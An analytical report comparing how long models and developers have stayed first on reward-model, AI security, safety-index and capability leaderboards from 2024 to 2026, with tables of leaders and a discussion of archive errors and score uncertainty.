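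This is partly because the model is strong. Chen and colleagues compare it with newer reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge, and the two with RewardBench 2 scores get only about 70 and 71. Skywork's model also scores highest in their main comparison on RM-Bench, which tests whether writing style biases a reward model's judgments. It gets 92.8, ahead of Chen and colleagues' own system.

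But few of the later models were serious attempts to beat it. In 2026, for instance, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models to test a new design that gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The models scored 65.6 and 65.7 on RewardBench 2, slightly below ArmoRM from 2024. To make the comparison fair, they trained one on ArmoRM's data. Most of the scores for other models in their main table come from Skywork's 2025 paper, but the table leaves out the 84.1 model. The best Skywork model in the table scores 78.2.

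Other recent work has concentrated on the instruction-following section of RewardBench 2. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reports a score of 55.0 for a system that writes its own marking criteria, compared with 41.9 for the best rival it tested. Skywork's model had scored 66.2 more than a year earlier.

A long lead would also be likely by chance if few new models entered. Malik and colleagues had already tested more than 100 reward models when they introduced RewardBench 2. If ten more entered after Skywork took the lead, and all the models were equally good, Skywork would have had about a 91% chance of staying first. Ai2 kept adding models for a time, since the last change in its file history is a new entry called PGRM, but that history doesn't show how many serious challengers there were after July 2025.

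The model's long stay at the top is therefore good evidence that it was well ahead of its rivals in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence that developers could not have built a better one since, because many of them had switched to using a general language model as the judge.

### Do the new judges count as leaders?

A generative judge is a language model that reads the replies, usually writes an assessment, and then picks one or rates them. The best judge in Chen and colleagues' study, Skill-RM, scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2, 0.9 points more than Skywork's ordinary model.

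Skill-RM is a set of instructions and tools for an existing language model, in this case Qwen3.5-27B. The model first identifies which criteria apply to a request, then opens only the material it needs, such as a checklist or a program that can run code. It records evidence on each criterion before it decides. Without Skill-RM, the same model scored 81.1.

A judge and a conventional reward model can be scored on the same test under different conditions. Malik and colleagues tested ordinary language models as judges in two ways, asking for the best of the four replies or for a separate rating of each, and reported whichever worked better. A judge that sees all four replies together can compare them directly, while a conventional reward model has to score each one without seeing the others. Reporting the better of two results also gives the judge a small advantage.

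Extra information makes a larger difference. Skill-RM's score rose to 86.0 when Chen and colleagues gave it material specific to each item, such as a reference answer or the result of an automatic check. They list this result separately because the standard test doesn't provide such material.

| What Qwen3.5-27B received | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| The standard test only | 81.1 |
| General guidance added to the prompt | 77.7 |
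| A tool for running Python code | 82.7 |
| General and item-specific material added to the prompt | 84.6 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 |
| Skill-RM with item-specific material | 86.0 |

The same language model can thus score from 77.7 to 86.0 depending on the set-up, a range four times as large as Skywork's lead over LMUnit. A row labelled only "Qwen3.5-27B" could therefore be above or below Skywork's model. Chen and colleagues mark the scores in their table that they had to reproduce themselves or that come from a different protocol, but a reader who copies only the numbers would lose those marks.

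More computation can also raise a trained reward model's score. One of Wang and colleagues' models scored 56.5 when it rated each reply once and 65.6 when it averaged 32 ratings per reply.

Even the best of these results is below the 86.5 scored by Skywork's experimental model, which Chen and colleagues left out of their comparison. Who leads in late 2026 therefore depends on which entries count. Skywork's model that scored 84.1 leads among ordinary trained reward models. Skill-RM leads if judges are included, and Skywork's experimental model leads if experimental versions are included too.

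### Misremembered ranks

A claim about first place can change as researchers repeat it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez write in an appendix that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench when the model came out, but their main text says it ranked first only among models of that size.

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Skywork's two reward models ranked first and seventh in October 2024. Skywork's report lists the 27-billion-parameter model first, so the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was seventh. Retraining raised the smaller model's score from 92.5 to 93.1, still below the larger model's score before retraining. By September 2025 the retrained smaller model was eleventh.

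Even the 2024 report could mislead readers about the smaller model's leaderboard rank. Its main table lists the model fourth, behind the larger Skywork model, one outside model and a test version the team trained on unfiltered data, but the table includes only a selection of leading models.

The smaller model's popularity may have contributed to the mistake, since a researcher is much more likely to have used it than INF-ORM, which tops the frozen table. The smaller model came seventh, but according to Ghazaryan and Dönmez, it had 77,305 downloads in the 30 days to 27 July 2026, compared with 84 for INF-ORM.

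Other claims were right at first and then went out of date. *AdaJudge* (January 2026) says that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B "leads the RewardBench leaderboard" and cites the 2024 Skywork report. The model did lead when Skywork wrote the report, but INF-ORM had been ahead for at least a year by the time *AdaJudge* came out.

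## Who has led one monthly security ranking since February 2025

F5 Labs' CASI leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they resist attack, has a much more complete record of its past leaders than RewardBench does. Its archive holds 19 dated editions, from February 2025 to August 2026. The top model changed seven times in those 18 months, but every leader was a version of Anthropic's Claude.

### What CASI scores and who publishes it

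The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that a model is better at resisting jailbreaks and prompt injections. The score reflects how many attacks succeed and how severe and complex the attacks are, and F5 also considers how much computing power an attack needs. The tables also show capability, the trade-off between risk and performance, and the cost of running a model relative to its CASI score, but the ranking uses only the CASI score.

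F5 Labs adds more than 10,000 new attack prompts every month, according to its *CASI Leaderboard* (2025). Unlike on RewardBench, a model's score can therefore change even if the model doesn't, and an older model can regain first place.

The AI security company CalypsoAI started the leaderboard, and F5 took it over in 2025. F5 also sells AI security products. Alspach (2026), in *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity*, reported that in late June 2026 it launched a platform for finding, testing and protecting the AI models that businesses use. F5 benefits if customers believe that models are vulnerable and need frequent testing, but it is less clear what it would gain by ranking one developer's models above another's. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) describes the scores as comparative measures and "not permanent safety certifications".

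### The leaders in each edition

F5 Labs publishes a second ranking, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), which began in May 2025. It covers longer, multi-step attacks on models that work as agents.

| Edition | Date on the table | CASI leader | Score | ARS leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 February | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.25 | – | – |
| March 2025 | 3 March | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.94 | – | – |
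| April 2025 | 4 April | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.30 | – | – |
| May 2025 | 28 April | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.88 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.67 |
| June 2025 | 16 June | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.12 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.85 |
| July 2025 | 7 July | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.36 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.99 |
| August 2025 | 1 August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.57 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.99 |
| September 2025 | 22 September | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.03 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.99 |
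| October 2025 | 12 November | Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.42 |
| November 2025 | 12 November | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.89 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.01 |
| December 2025 | 3 December | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.81 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.05 |
| January 2026 | 8 January | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.86 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.05 |
| February 2026 | 3 February | Unusable | – | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.05 |
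| March 2026 | 2 March | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.93 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.05 |
| April 2026 | 30 March | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.30 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.57 |
| May 2026 | 7 May | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.57 |
| June 2026 | 3 June | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.63 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.57 |
| July 2026 | 6 July | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.26 |
| August 2026 | 6 August | Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 92.33 |

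The CASI table for February 2026 is unusable because it repeats April's results. Without it, the record contains eight stretches in first place, the last of which was still going when the record ended. Counting each stretch from the leader's first table to the next leader's, the longest was Sonnet 4's, at about 21 weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for at least 19 weeks, and possibly much longer, since it was already first when the record began. Haiku 4.5 led twice, for three weeks and then for 14.

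Seven reigns ended in the 79 weeks on record, an average of about 11 weeks per reign by the method used above for RewardBench, compared with seven weeks on Epoch AI's capability index. Sonnet 4 led for almost five months, which would have been the second-longest lead in Epoch AI's data, ahead of the little over three months for OpenAI's o1. But CASI's monthly tables miss short reigns, which makes its leaders look more durable.

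In six of the seven changes, the new leader was a model appearing in the table for the first time. In the other, in April 2026, Haiku 4.5 regained the lead from Sonnet 4.6.

Fable 5's position also shows how much listing dates matter. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, suspended it for 18 days after a US government order and restored it on 1 July. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) lists the revised version among the models new to the August tests. If F5 Labs had tested Fable 5 in time for the July edition, Sonnet 5 might not have led that month.

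Fable 5 had lost first place by 4 December 2026, about 17 weeks after the August edition. The snapshot F5 Labs (2026) showed that day had Claude Haiku 5.5 first with 94.90. Fable 5 was no longer in the top five, though Fable 5.2 was fifth. If the lead changed only once after August, the average time in first place rises to about 12 weeks. Any other change would lower that average.

### Why the developer has not changed

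An Anthropic model ranked first in every dated copy of CASI from February 2025 to December 2026. If Anthropic also led between those copies, its lead had lasted at least 22 months, more than three times as long as OpenAI's lead on Epoch's index had lasted by June 2026. The full length of Anthropic's lead is unknown because it may have begun before the first copy and had not ended by the last.

Anthropic's lead is very unlikely to be luck. The usable top tens contain 52 different models from 11 developers, and 13 of the 52 are Anthropic's. Seven different models have led the ranking, all of them Anthropic's. The chance that seven different models picked at random from the 52 would all be Anthropic's is about 1 in 78,000.

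This calculation rules out pure chance, but it doesn't show that Claude models would lead on every security test. The same team has run CASI throughout, first at CalypsoAI and then at F5. If Claude models share a trait that this team's scoring method rewards, that trait would help each new Claude model. The 18 editions are therefore not independent confirmations that Anthropic's models are the safest.

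Anthropic's lead over other developers has also varied a lot. In August 2025 the best model from any other company, Microsoft's Phi-4, was 17 points behind. By May 2026 GPT-5.4 had reduced the gap to 2.9 points. The gap widened to 10.7 in June, when scores fell across the table, and was down to 1.1 on 4 December, when GPT-5.6 Terra was fourth. Anthropic's 22 months in first place make its position look more secure than it was by December.

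A company that chose Anthropic in February 2025 because of CASI would have had no reason to change supplier by August 2026, but it would have had to switch models seven times to keep using the top-ranked one.

Most of that switching would have gained little. If a company had adopted Haiku 4.5 in November 2025 and kept it until August 2026, its model would have ranked in the top three in every usable edition and never been more than 2.1 points behind the leader.

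### A different order for agents

The top model has changed less often on the ARS ranking than on CASI, but the top developer has changed one more time than on CASI. ARS has had five changes of top model in 16 editions, most recently in August 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini took first place. GPT-5.4 Mini was seventh on CASI that month.

The two rankings had the same leader in only seven of the 15 editions that can be compared. While Sonnet 4 led CASI from June to October 2025, it was between fourth and sixth on ARS. F5 Labs could have truthfully called either Sonnet 4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet its top-ranked model that summer, so a claim to first place is ambiguous without the name of the ranking.

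OpenAI's lead in August may be due more to which models F5 Labs listed than to any improvement. GPT-5.4 Mini's score rose by less than a point from July, to 92.33. Sonnet 5, which led in July with 98.26, is missing from the August ARS table but appears in the CASI table of the same date. Its score would have had to fall by more than 15 points for it to drop out of the top ten, and F5 Labs doesn't explain its absence. If F5 Labs left it out for a reason other than its score, Anthropic may still have had the most resistant model.

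GPT-5.4 Mini is also much less capable than Fable 5, CASI's leader that month. It averaged 16.6% on the capability tests F5 Labs uses, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. A buyer who needs an agent for difficult work may therefore have little use for the top ARS model. In 2025 F5 Labs suggested that small models sometimes withstand complicated attacks because they cannot follow them.

Repeated first places on ARS are weaker evidence than they look, because many scores stay exactly the same from one edition to the next. Phi-4 scored 87.34 in 12 consecutive editions, and Opus 4.5 led four consecutive editions with the same score of 98.05. F5 Labs seems to have carried old results forward. If so, Opus 4.5's four first places come from a single measurement.

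### How fast the top ten turns over

The rest of the CASI table changes quickly. Between October and November 2025, four of the ten models were replaced:

- **Out:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.
- **In:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS 120b and DeepSeek-R1.

The share replaced was 40%, but turnover grew by only 2/10, or 0.2, that month under the formula from Iñiguez and colleagues, which counts only models that have never been in the top ten before. Only the two new Claudes count, because GPT-OSS 120b had been in September's top ten and DeepSeek-R1 was in the tables from early 2025.

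Competition from better models doesn't account for all four departures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October score of 91.22 would have put it fourth in November, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast also scored high enough in October to stay in. If October scores had stayed the same, the two new Claudes would have pushed out only Grok 4 and Phi-4, but Phi-4 stayed in.

Over the whole record, turnover reached 5.2 (52/10). It grew by an average of 0.23 a month, so about 2.3 models entered the top ten for the first time each month. None of the ten models from February 2025 was still in the top ten in August 2026.

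Across the 18 usable editions, the leading model changed in seven of the 17 comparisons between one edition and the next, or 41%. At that rate, a model would typically stay first for between two and three editions. The same developer held first place in all 18.

### Errors in the archive

The February 2026 CASI table, dated 3 February, has the same ten models and scores as the April edition. It includes GPT-5.4, which Epoch AI dates to 5 March. F5 Labs' *CASI Leaderboard Shifts, Developer Role Attack, and Three Concerning Incidents* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, its mini and nano versions, and MiniMax-M2.5 as new in April's tests, but all four are in the February table.

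The original table was probably correct when F5 Labs published it. *AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than AI Security* (2026), the company's commentary at the time, reported that MiniMax M2 had moved into the top ten, but the archived table doesn't include that model. Someone seems to have overwritten February's results later, so even an official archive can be a poor guide to what readers saw at the time.

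Other figures from F5 Labs show that Opus 4.5, the leader in January, had lost first place by February. *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.06 for February. It also reports that Opus 4.5's score varied by 2.29 points in total between February and May. Since Opus 4.5 scored 95.47 in March, it cannot have scored more than 97.76 in February.

The same method points to Haiku 4.5 as its successor. Haiku 4.5's scores varied by 1.62 points over those four months, but its scores from March to May (96.90, 98.30 and 98.32) span only 1.42, so its February score must have been either 96.70 or 98.52. In March, F5 Labs wrote that every Anthropic model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet had dropped slightly. If that includes Haiku 4.5, its February score was 98.52, which was higher than Sonnet 4.5's. The faulty table also ranks Haiku 4.5 first, so it may be right about the leader by coincidence.

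April's leader is uncertain for a different reason. Haiku 4.5 is first in the table with 98.30, but F5 Labs later reported that Sonnet 4.5, which isn't in the table, had scored 98.43 that month. Starting with the April edition, the CASI tables include only the newest model in each Claude line, so Sonnet 4.6 had replaced Sonnet 4.5.

In the archive's July 2026 entry, the table lists Sonnet 5 first with 93.08 and Haiku 4.5 second with 92.54, but the notes below it describe Haiku 4.5 as still at the top. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), published eight days later, confirms that the table is right and Sonnet 5 had the highest score.

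Several smaller slips don't affect who led CASI, but they could mislead anyone who analyses the tables automatically:

- The October 2025 edition has the same date as November's, 12 November.
- August 2025's top ten has only nine rows. The missing model is probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about 85 in both July and September. Its absence would look like a departure followed by a return.
- The first edition credits Phi-4, in second place, to Anthropic instead of Microsoft.
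- The August 2026 table isn't in score order. Opus 5, with 94.68, is above Sonnet 5, with 97.62. A program that took ranks from the order of the rows would put Opus 5 second when it was really fourth.

### What the errors do to an estimate

The leader changed so few times that an error in one month's ranking can noticeably alter the average reign. Each average in the table below is the same 79 weeks, from February 2025 to August 2026, divided by the number of reigns that ended.

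| How the researcher reads the archive | Changes of model | Average reign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every table as archived | 8 | 9.8 weeks |
| Leaves out February 2026 | 7 | 11.2 weeks |
| Leaves out February and believes the July notes | 6 | 13.1 weeks |
| Uses the reconstructed February leader and counts Sonnet 4.5 in April | 9 | 8.7 weeks |

The third reading is wrong, but someone who relied on the archive's notes instead of its tables could easily reach it. The fourth probably comes closest to showing which model scored highest in each round of tests. The second is the best record of which model readers saw in first place, apart from the missing month.

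The median reign varies even more than the average, from about 13 weeks in the second reading to five in the fourth, because two extra changes of leader split some of the longer reigns into shorter ones. Opus 4.5's reign shrinks from 13 weeks to nine, and Haiku 4.5's second listed reign from 14 weeks to nine.

These differences affect estimates of how long a claim stays true. If leaders lose first place at a constant rate, an average reign of 8.7 weeks means that 5% of new leaders will still be first after 26 weeks. With an average reign of 13.1 weeks, 14% will.

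The dates are also uncertain, because a table shows only that the lead changed at some point since the previous edition, and editions were up to 52 days apart. Sonnet 4, for example, took first place on CASI sometime between 28 April and 16 June 2025, so the start date of its lead could be off by up to seven weeks.

The result for developers is the same under all four readings, because Anthropic made every model that could have led CASI in February, April or July 2026.

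## How other safety rankings and general capability rankings compare

Between December 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic also came first on three other safety rankings, tying with OpenAI on one of them. No company has dominated general capability rankings in the same way. On Epoch AI's index, first place has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic since early 2024, and a typical leader has lasted about seven weeks.

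### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times, at intervals of five to seven months. The first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. Anthropic got the best grade, a C, according to United Nations University. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. The table gives the scores from the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the two editions since.

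| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

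The top three have kept the same order since July 2025. Anthropic's score has hardly changed, but its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points to 0.36 and then stayed about the same. Company policies change more slowly than model line-ups, so it isn't surprising that one company led all four editions while the top model on CASI changed seven times.

Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−.

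The largest moves in July 2026 were below the top three. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score improved, but its December score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that. xAI lost almost half its score, and would have come fifth if it had kept its earlier 1.17 points.

A few small grading changes could have altered the December order. Only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth. If all seven reviewers grade all six domains and every grade counts equally, one reviewer who raises one grade from a D to a C adds 1/42, or 0.024 points, to a company's score. Three such changes would have brought Meta level with xAI. In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba were 0.01 points apart, less than the effect of a single change.

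### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company that the institute first graded in July 2026, came last. It told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. The company said that businesses using its open-weight models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build in whatever safety controls they need.

The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one that covers how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning (further training on new data). A company that publishes a model's parameters has little control over what other people train the model to do.

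Publishing model parameters doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish the parameters of leading models and scored higher. The Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, to engage seriously with existential safety, and to improve its weak results on safety tests. Mistral could do the first two without withholding any model.

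Cooperation with the institute may matter more. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, and they took the last four places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the survey also asks about matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblower protection. A company that doesn't answer could therefore lose points in several domains. But companies with few safety practices to report may be less inclined to answer, in which case the survey didn't cause their low rank.

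The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might weigh the six domains differently. That would be unlikely to change the leader, since Anthropic had the best letter grade, or shared it, in every domain. (The institute puts OpenAI first for risk assessment, where the top three companies all got a C+.)

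Weighting the domains differently could change the order below the top three. In the current harms domain, which includes the results of safety tests on models, Meta got a D− while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−. Meta ranks above them overall mainly because of its policies and disclosures. A buyer who wants to know how a company's models behave may therefore learn more from the current harms grade than from the overall rank.

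### Two rankings of the models themselves

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests models directly. Its Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score is safer. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the six tests that go into the average:

- how useful the model is for answering biology questions that could also help someone cause harm
- how well it resists jailbreaks
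- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily pressure can make it give answers it knows to be false
- whether it deceives others in text-based scenarios
- how likely it is to take intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on risk, 33.6, soon after its release on 24 November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, led both of the Center's capability rankings but came ninth on risk. Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability.

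This result is some evidence against the possibility that Claude models lead CASI only because its scoring happens to reward a trait they share. Opus 4.5 also led CASI in December 2025, but the Center's tests come from a different group and mostly measure things other than resistance to attack. Tests that differ this much are less likely to favour Claude for the same accidental reason.

The AI Safety Index draws on the Center's tests, as well as the Stanford benchmarks HELM Safety and HELM AIR and the TrustLLM benchmark. A model that does well on the Center's tests therefore also helps its developer's grade in the index, so the index is not a third independent confirmation.

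FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, published a ranking of four models on 29 July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area, such as biology or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
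|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is too wide for small scoring choices to explain. The order within the top pair is unknown, because $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of breaking each one. One might cost $15,000 to break and the other ten times as much.

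FAR.AI warns that even the top result doesn't certify a model as secure. It tested a representative set of attacks, not every attack, and its main figures are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Who was first in July 2026

Several rankings published results in July 2026, and their leaders were not the same.

| Ranking | Leader | What it measures |
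|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Anthropic | Company practices |
| CASI, 6 July | Claude Sonnet 5 | Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injections |
| ARS, 6 July | Claude Sonnet 5 | Resistance to multi-step attacks on agents |
| FAR.AI, 29 July | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, level | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| RewardBench 2 | Probably Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy of reward models |
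| Epoch Capabilities Index, early July | GPT-5.5 Pro | General capability |

Some of these answers differ because the rankings cover different things. Skywork's reward model could not appear on CASI because it scores replies rather than writing them. The AI Safety Index does not list models.

CASI and FAR.AI both measure resistance to attack, but their rankings had different leaders in July mainly because they had tested different models. FAR.AI did not test Sonnet 5, and CASI's July table did not yet include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released three days after the table's date.

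The rankings also use evidence from different dates. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July edition on 3 June, before the public release of Fable 5, Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had not released CASI's leader by then, so its first places on the index and on CASI are not for the same products, even if a reader sees both in the same week.

Rankings of companies and of models also differ below first place. Google DeepMind has come third for company practices in each of the last three editions, well ahead of the companies below it. But its Gemini 3 Pro came ninth on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, and FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. xAI did poorly in both kinds of ranking. It got a failing grade in July, and its Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four models FAR.AI tested.

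### How long capability leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score. After GPT-4, which held first place for 352 days, the models that led longest were o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), GPT-5 (61) and o3-pro (58), according to Epoch AI.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Epoch counts Claude 3 Opus as the first of the 17 new leaders, so there were 16 changes after it.

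CASI's leaders lasted longer, about 11 weeks on average, but its monthly tables could have missed models that led only briefly. In Epoch's later data, 11 new models took first place between 1 February 2025 and 6 August 2026, the period F5's archive covers. Someone who checked Epoch's index only on the dates of F5's usable tables would still have seen all 11. Those tables show only seven changes of leader on CASI.

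Even so, this is weak evidence that safety leads last longer. If both rankings changed leaders at random and at the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would happen about half the time.

The rankings differ much more clearly in how often the leading developer changes. In data Epoch AI used for a September 2026 analysis, first place passed to a different developer nine times between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026. The eight completed stretches in first place averaged about 15 weeks, and the longest was OpenAI's 216 days from April to November 2025. Over a similar period, no other developer displaced Anthropic on CASI or the AI Safety Index.

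No Anthropic model led Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, so having the most capable model can't explain Anthropic's first places on the safety rankings during those 21 months. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro was the most capable model ranked on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, but it placed ninth.

### Capability rankings disagree as well

In each of the first three months of 2026, the leader in Arena's user rankings differed from the leader on Epoch's tests. The Arena column below comes from MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) for January and February, and from Arena (2026) for March.

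| Month in 2026 | First on Arena's text ranking | First on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March |

This may be partly because the rankings include different models. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which led Epoch's index for most of the period, do not appear in Arena's top tens, probably because Arena did not offer them to voters. But the two rankings also put the same models in a different order, which can differ because Arena measures which replies voters prefer and Epoch measures performance on set tasks. In March, GPT-5.4 came sixth on Arena, behind Opus 4.6, while Epoch's September data put GPT-5.4 about 1.5 points ahead of Opus 4.6.

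Arena also lists some models twice, with and without extended reasoning. In February, Opus 4.6 held both first and second place, and the top ten contained only seven different models. Epoch gives each model one score whatever its settings, so a developer can fill more of the top ten on Arena than on Epoch with the same number of models.

Four of the entries in Arena's February top ten had not been there in January, and three more entered in March. By the measure from Iñiguez and colleagues, turnover grew by 0.35 a month, compared with 0.23 on CASI. Two month-to-month changes are too few to show that Arena's top ten generally changes faster, particularly as several developers released new models in February.

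Rankings can also have the same leader but show different leads. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put it first with a score of 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from another developer. In Epoch's figures from June and July, it is almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. The scales differ, so the gaps are not directly comparable. The runners-up differ too. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.5 as the closest rival, but that model is clearly behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index.

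Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at maximum effort with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, because Anthropic's safeguards can pass some sensitive requests to the older model. Some of the answers it tested may therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

### A leader revised after the fact

Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, so a model's place in Epoch's historical rankings can change after the model's release. In the summer of 2026, a recalculation changed which model ranked first.

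| Date | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June, as reported by ProPakistani | 161 | 160 | Fable 5 |
| 16 June, as reported by The Aggregate Digest | 160.87 | 158.9 | Fable 5 |
| Early July, Epoch's analysis of reigns | 161.00 | 161.29 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| 1 September, Epoch's later data | 162.48 | 161.71 | Fable 5 |

The news site ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken first place, Anthropic's first lead on the index since 2024. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks test scores, reported a larger margin of almost two points. Both reports match Epoch's announcement of a new record. By early July, however, Epoch treated GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader in an analysis, as if Fable 5 had never held first place. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again.

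New benchmarks are a likely cause of the first reversal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), dated 8 July, says Epoch began tracking nine more benchmarks in June and another 13 since. Seven of the latest additions feed into the index. Epoch also warns in its analysis that such additions can shift earlier scores slightly, though it doesn't link them to this change of leader.

Between mid-June and early July, Fable 5 gained about 0.1 points, while GPT-5.5 Pro gained between 1 and 2.4, depending on which June report is right. The two models had started with nearly equal scores, so stretching or shifting Epoch's whole scale would have moved them by about the same amount and can't alone explain the difference. New results for GPT-5.5 Pro, or new tests that suited it, could explain it. From July to September, Fable 5 gained 1.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro gained 0.4. The return of public access to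 Fable 5 in July may have allowed more testing, but Epoch's data don't show whether this is why its score rose.

None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In the July data, the range was 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5 and 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The September ranges are narrower but still overlap almost completely. By September, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also within 1.5 points of the lead.

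The revision considerably changes how long individual models held first place. On the July figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was still first and Fable 5 had never led. On the September figures, GPT-5.5 Pro lost first place after 47 days, and Fable 5 had led for 84 days by 1 September. OpenAI's run of first places, which began in December 2025, also ends on these figures, after 180 days. A person who checked the live index in mid-June, early July and September would have seen Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and then Fable 5 again, but the September history shows only one change.

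The typical length is much more stable. In the September data, the 16 reigns that ended after GPT-4's have a median of 48 days, still about seven weeks, and an average of 52 days, up from 49. The September data contain 17 leaders after GPT-4, the same number as in July, even though Fable 5 is now one of them, so one earlier model has dropped out of the count. Epoch also changed the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded o1, from 25 March 2025 to 31 March, which lengthens o1's reign from 98 days to 104.

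## When a change of leader is only chance

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro swapped places on Epoch's index in the summer of 2026 while the ranges around their scores overlapped almost completely. Scores have ranges because a test contains only a sample of the questions its organisers could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score. A second run on the same questions can also change the result, since a chat model may answer the same request differently each time. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error. For a score that is simply the share of items a model passes, the formula is:

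SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share passed and n is the number of items. A model that passes 80 items out of 100 has a standard error of 4 points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the long-run value, so the model would probably score between 72% and 88% on an unlimited number of similar items. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

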